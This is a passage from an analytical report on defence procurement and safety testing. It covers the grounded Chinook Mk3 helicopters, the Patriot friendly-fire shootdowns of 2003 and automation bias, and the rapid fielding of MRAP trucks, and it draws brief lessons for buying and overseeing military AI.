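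This last problem is the most serious, because money and goodwill can't fully solve it. Programmers can easily record which requirement each piece of code serves, as DO-178C requires, while they are writing it. Otherwise, someone has to work out years later what each piece was for, perhaps without the people who wrote it. If the structure of the code makes it hard to analyze, the only remedy may be to rewrite it. Flight trials couldn't make up for the missing evidence, because a dangerous fault may be too rare to appear in a few hundred hours of flying. The ministry also had only eight helicopters over which to spread the cost of this work.

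### From delivery to service

The ministry let the Mk3 fly only above 500 feet, clear of clouds, and when the pilot could steer by looking outside without relying on the displays. These restrictions applied day and night and allowed only limited flight trials. They ruled out the low night flying that special forces need, as well as landings in Afghan dust, where pilots can lose sight of the ground.

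The Independent reported that the helicopters went into air-conditioned hangars in Wiltshire. The ministry wrote £205 million off their value, which left them worth about as much as their usable spare parts. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) quotes Edward Leigh, then chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, calling the purchase "one of the most incompetent procurements of all time".

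The ministry looked at twelve options and in June 2004 chose a project called Fix to Field, which would have made the Mk3 both airworthy and fit for special operations. The first detailed price was too high, and negotiations to bring it down dragged on. In March 2007, with more troops going to Afghanistan, the ministry dropped the project and decided to convert the helicopters to roughly the standard of the existing Mk2 fleet, a plan it called Reversion.

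The ministry decided so quickly that it didn't consult Boeing, and its cost estimate later rose by 70 percent. It defended itself in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth*, saying that a full investment appraisal would have taken several months and that talking to Boeing early would have put Fix to Field at risk. The ministry says it signed a $115 million contract with Boeing on December 14, 2007.

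The National Audit Office was not convinced that Reversion was the better plan. It found that Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more but was "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", as Flight International reported. In its June 2008 report, *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*, the office accepted that Reversion would deliver helicopters two years sooner, but said Reversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster on the original fix.

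The first converted helicopter flew in July 2009. The UK government's *Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* records that all eight reached the front-line command before the end of 2010, which allowed more Chinook support for Afghanistan. They arrived there nine years after delivery and twelve years later than originally planned. The auditors put the total cost at £422 million, or nearly £53 million per helicopter, excluding the cost of maintaining the night-flying equipment that the RAF had fitted to other Chinooks as a stopgap.

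Nobody ever produced the missing evidence. The ministry paid to remove the cockpit that needed it.

### Did the rule ground usable helicopters?

Someone who blames the rule can point out that the helicopters worked and met the contract's requirements. The Dutch were flying with similar displays. Meanwhile, British soldiers traveled on roads where insurgents buried bombs. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the absence of the Mk3 led to more of these journeys and put lives at greater risk, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009).

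The ministry disputed some of this, saying that the number of helicopters had matched commanders' needs until mid-2006. Its own modeling, published by the auditors in 2004, had found Britain 17 percent short of helicopter lift for land operations, but that figure measured the fleet against planning scenarios, not requests from commanders in Afghanistan. If the ministry is right, the loss ran from mid-2006 until the helicopters arrived, mostly during 2010. Eight helicopters for about four years is about 32 helicopter-years, still a large loss for a fleet of around 40 Chinooks.

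The committee blamed the contract, calling the purchase without access to the source code "irresponsible". The six Mk2a helicopters support its view, because they came from the same manufacturer in the same order and the RAF put them into service immediately. If the ministry had bought 14 Mk2as, or had asked for the software evidence before signing, it would probably have had eight more helicopters in service years earlier. A stricter contract might not have produced a certified Mk3, since the software could have failed the analysis, but the ministry would have learned that before it spent £259 million.

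The purchase contract is the better explanation of why the helicopters were grounded, but it doesn't explain why they stayed grounded for so long. The ministry took six years after delivery to sign a contract for any repair, and the repair took another three. If it had ordered the conversion when the helicopters arrived, they might have been ready in about 2005, before the shortage in Afghanistan became acute. Neither the airworthiness rule nor the missing clause forced the ministry to spend six years choosing and negotiating a repair.

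### Could the ministry have waived the rule?

In the British system, testers at Boscombe Down, the military's aircraft test center, make a recommendation, and the armed service then decides whether to release the aircraft for use. The service could therefore have released the Mk3 against the testers' advice, but there is no official sign that anyone proposed this. The ministry has never listed its twelve options in its public replies to Parliament. An anonymous contributor to *Chinook HC3s*, a thread on a pilots' forum, asked whether somebody might simply accept the risk and fly the helicopters against Boscombe Down's advice, but that is evidence only that the idea had occurred to people.

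The RAF had already released an earlier Chinook, the Mk2, despite warnings about its engine control software. In 1993 the contractor EDS-Scicon stopped checking that software after examining less than a fifth of the code because it had found 485 anomalies, according to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reported that Boscombe Down refused to recommend release and that one of its documents called a flaw in the system "positively dangerous".

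In June 1994 a Chinook Mk2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Collins reported in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that some specialists suspected the software, but nobody has proved it was the cause. The RAF blamed the two pilots, and the government withdrew that finding in 2011 after a judge reviewed it. The Mk2 later became Britain's most useful helicopter in Afghanistan, so people on either side can cite the waiver. The waiver's most lasting effect may have been on the inquiry, because nobody had finished checking the software before the crash, which made it much harder to rule out as a cause afterwards.

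The ministry's planners assumed that each helicopter would fly 500 hours a year and that accidents would destroy one every 75,000 flying hours. At those rates, the chance of losing at least one of the eight Mk3s over 32 helicopter-years, or 16,000 flying hours, would have been roughly one in five. If the unproven displays had doubled the accident rate, the chance would have been about one in three, and a commander might reasonably have preferred that risk to sending soldiers by road. If the displays had made accidents ten times as likely, the RAF could have expected to lose two helicopters, each able to carry dozens of people. The software analysis was supposed to show which of these accident rates was closer to the truth.

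The ministry did accept a known risk on other helicopters. In 2003 it fitted some Mk2s with equipment for flying in very low light, to do part of the job intended for the Mk3. This took nine months and cost about £70 million, when the normal process could have taken five years. The equipment made the helicopter harder to fly. The command that ran Britain's battlefield helicopters still rated the equipment a key safety risk in 2009, and members of Parliament linked it to two crashes, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. The ministry kept using it because it let crews fly important missions they would not otherwise have attempted.

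So the rule shifted some of the risk from the Mk3 to the crews of other Chinooks and to soldiers in trucks. An airworthiness standard does not compare the risk of flying with the risk of travelling by road, and it is fair to criticize the ministry for applying the standard without making that comparison. But there is also a reason to treat the Mk3 differently from the other Chinooks. Pilots knew that the night package was awkward and could train for it, whereas a display that shows the wrong height in the dark may give no warning.

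### When the evidence is cheap

A buyer can get assurance evidence most easily before signing, when the supplier still wants the sale and the buyer can still choose another product. The ministry adopted this as a rule, telling the committee that it would no longer place contracts until it had a way to get essential source code or another acceptable way to show safety, and that it would count a refusal against a bidder. It also agreed to consider other countries' safety records, provided that the foreign certifier was competent and that the safety case dealt with any differences in how Britain would use the aircraft, a condition the Mk3 would have failed.

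Collecting evidence is also cheap while people are still building the product. The same applies to learned software, where the important records are of the training data. If the maker of the cargo drone's vision model doesn't keep a list of its training photographs, the army can't check later whether any showed snow-covered roofs. It would have to run new tests or pay for a new model. The Pentagon's buyers could ask for such records when they negotiate "any lawful use" terms with AI companies.

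Certification evidence costs less per aircraft when many aircraft share one design. At the end of 2008 the ministry began a program to give 46 Chinooks, including the eight Mk3s, a new digital cockpit. It could then spread the cost of certification over 46 aircraft instead of eight.

None of this guarantees that a buyer can get what it needs. A supplier may refuse to share its code or charge heavily for it, and the ministry acknowledged that foreign export controls might add further restrictions. In October 2025 a minister had to explain why a government review had flagged a certification risk on Britain's latest Chinook order. According to Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025), the concern was that information from the United States might not arrive in time.

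## The Patriot missile's friendly-fire deaths in 2003

Britain kept eight Chinooks in their hangars because it had no proof that their software was safe, whereas the US Army ignored many of the test results for its Patriot air-defense system. Tests and exercises had shown that Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and that friendly aircraft often failed to identify themselves to it. The Army took Patriot to war in Iraq in March 2003 without fixing either problem. Patriots destroyed all or nearly all of the Iraqi missiles they fired at, but they also shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen.

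### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A battery's radar tracks each object it detects, and a computer labels the object by its speed, height and path. One label is "anti-radiation missile", which means a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sees the labels as symbols on a screen. In the crew that MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describes, one officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires.

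Patriot has two firing modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode.

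The Army changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War because people can't direct the interception of a ballistic missile fast enough by hand. In 2003, a battery had about 90 seconds to detect and engage the shortest-range Iraqi missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

A system called identification friend or foe (IFF) is supposed to protect friendly aircraft. The battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler, unencrypted Mode 1. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

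### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, Kuwaiti time, two British Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defense. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams.

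The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes Britain's inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

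The Patriot crew also could not see the wider air picture, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. This isolation may explain why the crew never loaded the Mode 1 codes. Without them, it could ask the Tornado to identify itself only in Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without a working transponder, but the airmen didn't know theirs had failed.

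If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats but had done little work on spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal reports that this crew was following up to 50 tracks.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes.

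### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover and left the system running automatically, and that the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy.

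The F-16 pilot apparently thought the radar was Iraqi. Not all of his colleagues regretted its loss. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one as saying, "Those guys were locking us up on a regular basis," and adding that the Army now had one fewer radar to target them with.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could then fire only after someone had returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders time to check the target again.

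On April 2, a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile, and a second battery confirmed it. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no Iraqi missile. The shot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

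According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that operators at both batteries and the command center had mistaken the jet for a missile, and that the center had ordered the launch. Hawley says instead that radar interference created a false track, and that the Patriot missile then found the nearby F/A-18 with its own seeker. His version seems more likely because he had read the investigators' reports, the Army's history of the war also names interference as a possible factor, and Central Command never explained how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

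In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol worked out how such a false track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. Suppose a pulse from a neighboring Patriot bounces off the same aircraft and arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo. The first radar would register it as a second object 15 kilometers farther away (the speed of light times the delay, divided by two). At some heights and distances, this "ghost" would appear to fall like a short-range ballistic missile.

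Central Command said the matching reports from the two batteries made operators "increasingly confident". Postol was guessing, as his title indicates, but if the radars were interfering with each other as he suggested, their agreement was not independent evidence. Three neural networks with a shared weakness can likewise agree on a wrong answer.

### What the automation achieved

A Defense Science Board task force spent ten months reviewing Patriot's performance. According to its unclassified summary (Defense Science Board, 2005), Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine did any damage.

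Iraq fired at least 23 missiles. Of the 14 that Patriots did not engage, four were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army gave no official explanation for the other nine, though it implied in its report that at least three were heading for places where they posed no threat. Patriots shot down no cruise missiles, which fly low and can look like aircraft.

The Army's claims after the 1991 war gave reason to doubt its 2003 figures at first. It claimed 45 interceptions in 1991 and later cut the number to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The 2003 figures are more trustworthy because other sensors recorded the interceptions that the Board counted as certain.

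Those interceptions may have saved many lives. In 1991 a single Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it. *Machine Failing* (2024) points out that specialists knew about the error and had already written a software patch, but did not treat the problem as urgent. Using Patriot in 2003 probably saved more lives than it took, and the Board called its missile defense a substantial success.

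The newest interceptor, the PAC-3, is a point in favor of early fielding. In operational tests before the war, only two of seven destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. The Army used it anyway, and it accounted for two of the nine interceptions. (It was also the type that hit the F/A-18.)

But the Army did not have to accept the friendly losses to get the interceptions. Iraq flew no aircraft during the war. Philip Coyle, a former director of DOT&E, argued that if Patriot couldn't tell a plane from a missile, it needed much tighter rules on when to fire. The Army could have kept fast automation for ballistic missiles and demanded more evidence before a crew fired at anything that might be a jet.

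The mix of traffic made errors more likely. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. A system that labeled 9,999 out of every 10,000 friendly flights correctly would still mistake about four of the 41,000 for missiles, so with nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. This calculation is simplified, because many flights never came near a Patriot and others crossed several radars. In practice, 2 of 11 American engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The same rate of mislabeling friendly flights would hardly have mattered in the nuclear attack that Safeguard was meant for, which would have involved many warheads and few friendly aircraft.

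### What the Army already knew

The Board found three main shortfalls. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defense systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not skies with many friendly aircraft.

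Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had shown the software mislabeling targets. The Army did not fully fix the problem in its upgrades or tell its crews about it in training.

| Fault | Who had seen it | Part in the 2003 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft often failed to answer IFF signals | Units in exercises and tests in the region | The Tornado did not reply, though probably because of its own power fault |
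| Software gave targets the wrong label | Operational testers; crews reporting near misses in 1991 | It labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile |
| Units could not share one picture of the sky | Joint-service testers in the early 1990s | The crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link |
| Crews relied too much on automatic mode | Hawley, in an unpublished 1992 paper | An order to prepare the launchers set off the shot at the F/A-18 |

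Years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

### Automation bias

According to Hawley, automation bias makes people watch a machine less closely and accept its recommendations too readily. Both problems get worse when the machine is right for long periods, and operators who rarely do the job by hand are slower to take over when something goes wrong. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

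The Patriot shootings fit this description only in part. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's label, as the Army had taught them to do. They had almost nothing to check it against, with no data link and no reply from the aircraft. The bias was mostly in the Army, which had test results that should have made it more suspicious of the system. The F/A-18 case looks more like a misunderstanding of the controls. Commanders no longer trusted the system to fire on its own and had added a human check, but the check failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what his order would do.

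Other research supports this. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defense systems in several countries, describes how operators have gone from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that over-reliance on AI has harmed users and bystanders, in some cases fatally. But case studies of accidents can't show how often over-reliance occurs, because they leave out the many times operators rightly trusted a machine or overruled it in time.

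Tests with military crews are better evidence, because the testers know what the right answer was. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews testing new Patriot software still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script, even after the Army had added the 2003 incidents to its training. He concluded that people are very poor at supervising a nearly automatic system for long periods, and that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice. The same problems could arise with AI tools that recommend targets.

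### A missing rule, an ignored test or poor training?

Training was poor. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". After 1991 the Army had put less experienced people in Patriot crews and trained them less. An Army briefing after the war found that officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. But instructors could hardly teach crews to expect false labels if nobody had passed on the test results.

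The Army had also dropped a safety rule, the early guidance against using automatic mode. This is directly relevant to the F/A-18 and F-16 cases, but less so to the Tornado, where the crew itself decided to fire. The Army had good reason to drop the rule for ballistic missiles, but it did not adequately replace it for aircraft. A broader requirement for "positive human control" did exist, but Hawley says that nobody ever clearly defined it and that officials treated it as met if someone was sitting at the console. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 could fail in the same way because it does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment".

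Ignoring test results was the most important cause, because it contributed to both the poor training and the faulty software. Even so, completely fixing Mode 4's general problems might not have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft's own transponder had failed. The exercises should have taught the Army that an aircraft's failure to respond to Mode 4 was weak evidence that it was hostile. The crew would have been more likely to hold fire if it had known this, or if the software had required more than a missing response and a steep descent to identify a threat.

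McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, goes further and rejects the search for a single cause. He argues that accidents in complex systems can come from the way parts interact, even when each part does its job. The Tornado case largely supports him, because the crew followed the rules, the pilot followed the published route, and the software applied its criteria as written. But that doesn't make every cause equally important, and the Army had years to correct the criteria.

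*Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon develops software. Contractors write to fixed requirements, and soldiers try the result near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. This argument supports replacing slow, step-by-step acquisition with quick releases and constant feedback from users. It is a good reason to put soldiers in front of the software earlier but a weaker reason to test less, because testers had reported Patriot's main faults well before the war, and the Army had twelve years and $3 billion in upgrade money to fix them. The testing law requires officials to report results but does not require a service to fix the faults that tests reveal.

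### What the mistakes cost

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred crews from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each shot. If a crew has 90 seconds to respond to an incoming missile and permission takes a minute to arrive, it has only 30 seconds to detect the missile, ask for permission and fire. Hawley says the change in effect took Patriot out of the war.

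The batteries were mechanically sound. Raytheon, which made them, had sent engineers to fix malfunctioning radars, and these were working by two days before the invasion. The Board found that the battalions operated reliably. The United States had deployed up to 40 batteries, and one can cost $225 million, so as much as $9 billion worth of working equipment could no longer do its job at the speed that justified automating it. By the "usable months" measure in the cargo drone example, a battery in this position would be 100 percent available and still nearly useless against a short-range missile.

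Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had held some back, the restriction could have led to more deaths than the two shootings did. Unreliable automation can therefore weaken a force even when it makes few mistakes, because commanders respond by switching off the feature they bought the system for. They may be right to do so. The Air Force was flying thousands of missions past these batteries, and its pilots had begun to see them as a threat.

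Holding Patriot back until the Army had fixed everything would have been worse, because it would have given up the nine interceptions. But the Army could have made most of the useful repairs without holding any batteries back. It could have narrowed the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, loaded the Mode 1 codes and taught crews about false labels.

### The repairs

Britain ordered an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army changed the chain of command to add oversight of firing decisions, and taught crews to question the system's labels. It also developed a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. By 2017, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings had built a trainer for the decision to fire, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with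 the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*.

Some of the harder changes did not happen. According to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened training as of 2017, still moved people out of crews before they became expert, and still needed Air Force approval for every Patriot shot. The Defense Science Board had expected a successor called MEADS to absorb Patriot by about 2015. But Patriot remains the Army's main air and missile defense system, and 18 countries use it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*.

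More human control also has risks. In a mass attack, operators who check every target can fall behind, and Hawley considers too little trust in automation a danger, as well as too much. The Board expected future batteries to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, which leaves less room for delay or error. Kuwait's air defenses faced that combination on the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. They shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM was still investigating the cause when it announced the losses, so the incident is evidence that identification remains difficult, but not that automation was to blame.

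## Armored trucks in Iraq and drones in Ukraine, where waiving rules helped

The Army had twelve years between its two wars with Iraq to fix Patriot, but far less time to protect its troops from roadside bombs after the 2003 invasion. Several companies already sold trucks that protected people against these bombs, and the Pentagon eventually bought thousands of them while still testing them. Ukraine has gone further since Russia's full-scale invasion and lets manufacturers vouch for the quality of their own drones. These are probably the two strongest cases for cutting rules in wartime, although the Pentagon cut fewer rules for the trucks than people tend to remember.

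### Where the time went

By December 2003, improvised bombs caused about half of American combat deaths in Iraq. According to *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009), the share ranged from 50 to 80 percent between mid-2005 and the spring of 2008. Most soldiers rode in Humvees, which sit low and have flat undersides. A mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, sits higher and has an angled underside that deflects the blast. Representative Duncan Hunter told colleagues that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the blast of one four feet up, which is correct if blast weakens with the square of distance.

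Marine commanders asked for 1,169 mine-resistant trucks in February 2005. The Marine Corps signed the first contract 21 months later, in November 2006, and the first trucks arrived three months after that. The program reached initial operational capability in October 2007, more than two and a half years after the request, according to Michael Sullivan's 2009 GAO testimony to Congress, *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*.

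So nearly two-thirds of the wait passed before anyone signed a contract. Lamb and colleagues blame the requirements process, in which the armed services decide what they need, rather than the rules for buying and testing. In March 2005 senior Marines heard a strong case for buying MRAPs at once, but the Corps decided to wait for a future vehicle that would be better protected and more mobile. Other officers argued that insurgents would build bigger bombs. That is a poor argument, since it would rule out any armor, and a bigger bomb takes longer to make and bury, which gives soldiers more chance to catch the people burying it. As late as March 2007, generals were telling Congress that the trucks were "unfunded requirements". Two months later Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the department's top purchasing priority.

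Waiving a test would not have helped in those two years, because there was no program to test. But the episode does support the advocates of speed on a more basic point, that waiting for a better product can kill people.

### The tests the Pentagon kept

The Navy official who approved production in February 2007 wanted the trucks as rapidly as possible but "without skipping any of the mandatory and required steps", according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The program changed the order of the steps. A program would normally finish testing before it sent anything to the troops, but this one tested, built and delivered trucks at the same time. The Pentagon ordered thousands of them before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended.

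The clearest waiver was of a restriction on foreign armor steel, which had nothing to do with safety. The Secretary of the Army granted it so that manufacturers could buy the steel from more countries. The program also got priority for scarce materials, and the government installed radios and jammers itself after delivery so that the truck makers didn't have to wait for them.

The Marine Corps gave contracts to nine companies and ordered four trucks from each for early trials. One company couldn't deliver its trucks in time, and another's fell short of the minimum requirements. Engineers began blast and driving tests on the rest in March 2007. In later phases they tested the trucks against the stronger bombs that were starting to appear and drove each truck up to 12,000 miles. The program bought 133 vehicles just for the blast tests. From October 2007 to June 2008, troops drove the trucks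 on realistic missions at a proving ground in Arizona.

The early tests ruled out two more companies' trucks, but the government had already ordered 110 of them without waiting for the results. Those 110 came to less than 1 percent of the 14,173 vehicles on order by mid-2008.

Deliveries rose from 10 trucks in February 2007 to 1,189 in December. By July 2009, 13,848 were in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Congress had provided about $22.7 billion to buy the fleet.

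Blast was the right test to keep. Without it, the army would learn that a hull was weak only when a bomb killed the people inside. Blast is also unusually easy to test for, because a given charge does much the same damage to a hull in Maryland as in Iraq, so testing a hundred or so vehicles could provide evidence about many thousands.

### The faults that reached the field

The Pentagon's testing office rated all six models effective, and survivable against the bombs specified in the requirement. It rated two of them unsuitable, mainly because they broke down too often, according to the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*. One, the RG-33L, was also hard to tow. The two manufacturing units that built these models held about a fifth of the orders. The testing office accepted that the war made the rush necessary but noted that the speed left little chance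 to change a design before troops used it.

The trucks also rolled over in nearly 40 of the at least 66 accidents that the Defense Department recorded in about eight months up to June 2008. CBS News attributed the rollovers to bad roads, weak bridges and driver error. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that three Green Berets drowned in Afghanistan when their vehicle rolled into a canal. Longer driving trials would probably have given drivers better warning, but would not have made the bridges stronger.

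Maintenance was harder still, because five manufacturers had built five different families of truck. At Bagram Air Field in 2010, mechanics lost a special nut from the oil pan of a brand-new MRAP, and the truck was out of use for weeks while they waited for another. Flying a vehicle to the war cost more than $100,000, about ten times as much as sending it by sea and land (Breaking Defense, *The Great MRAP Debate*, 2012).

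DOT&E's *FY 2010 Annual Report* (2010) says that testing showed some models needed improvements and that the program made them rapidly. "Rapid fielding does not mean we bypass testing," the office's director wrote. The office has an interest in that conclusion, but its later record supports it. In 2017, the Marine Corps designed new doors to help crews get out of one model after an explosion. Live-fire tests found a weakness in the doors, and the Corps corrected it and tested them again (DOT&E).

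### Did the trucks save lives?

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, told USA Today that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. This can't be literally true, because it would mean that at most 7 percent of people in bombed Humvees survived, and in fact most did. He may have meant that people in Humvees were 14 times as likely to die. Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had pressed the Marine Corps to buy the trucks, cites a smaller figure from the Pentagon's inspector general, who found that one soldier died in an MRAP for every four or five who died in armored Humvees in similar bomb attacks in Iraq.

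The broader casualty data are harder to interpret. Bombs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq in November 2007, when the trucks began to arrive in numbers, and 5 percent in December 2008, when there were 10,000 trucks. But violence of every kind was falling over the same months, after the United States sent more troops and Sunni tribal leaders began to cooperate with them. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this obscures the trucks' effect. They estimate that if the trucks had come soon after the 2005 request and prevented 65 percent of deaths from bombs, American deaths to the end of 2008 would have been 2,612 instead of 4,221.

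The estimate of 1,609 lives saved looks too high. For a 65 percent reduction to save that many, bombs would have had to kill about 2,475 people after the trucks arrived. That is 59 percent of all the deaths in the war up to then, including those from the two years before the request. But even a quarter of the estimate would be about 400 lives.

The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011). They followed about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq over 71 months and compared each unit's monthly deaths with the numbers of light, medium and heavily armored vehicles it had, adjusting for month, province and unit type. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones, essentially armored Humvees, saved infantry lives at a cost they judged worthwhile. Replacing medium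 vehicles with heavy ones, the MRAPs, did not appreciably reduce deaths further.

Gayl objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan had used a narrow sample and ignored the evidence on what happens when a bomb hits each kind of vehicle. In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), they agree that a soldier is safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off, but argue that deaths per attack can fall while total deaths do not. Suppose bombs kill five soldiers a month in a battalion's Humvees. If MRAPs cut that to one, but the insurgents switch to shooting at soldiers on foot and kill four, the battalion still loses five soldiers a month. The economists found one shift of this kind in their data. Armored and cavalry units that received better-protected trucks drove them more and used their tanks and other tracked vehicles less, and their deaths rose.

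That is a good argument for counting all of a unit's deaths, but by adjusting for each month, they remove anything that affected every unit at once. If the arrival of the trucks discouraged insurgents from planting bombs across Iraq, as Gayl believes, their results would not show that benefit. They also admit that the Army's count of its trucks left some out, though they think too few to matter.

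Timing probably explains more of the disagreement than method does. Over three years, an MRAP cost about $435,000 more to buy, ship and run than an armored Humvee. Rohlfs and Sullivan valued a life saved at $7.5 million, so the extra armor would be worth its cost if every 17 trucks prevented one death in that time. To meet that standard, the roughly 9,000 trucks the Army swapped would have had to prevent about 14 or 15 deaths a month. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq over the whole period, from all causes, and far fewer by the time most of the trucks were there. By 2009, hardly any vehicle could have prevented enough deaths to meet the standard. Rohlfs and Sullivan found "very suggestive evidence" that the trucks would have been worth the money in a more violent period.

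The program therefore seems to have lost most of its value because of the delay in deciding to buy, and little because of the overlapping tests. Breaking Defense's reporter was in an MRAP when a bomb of about 250 pounds exploded under its front tire. All seven people aboard survived, and the reporter had no doubt about the trucks. The Pentagon's bill had reached at least $45 billion by 2012. It built 27,701 of the vehicles and planned to keep only about 43 percent of them, according to DOT&E.

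### How Ukraine shortened the path to the front

Ukraine's military needed to get small attack drones quickly. An operator steers these drones through a camera and crashes them into the target. The military also needed new versions whenever Russian forces learned to jam the old ones. At first the procedures for approving a weapon for service had no fixed order or time limit, and supply to units "dragged for months", according to the defense ministry (Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*).

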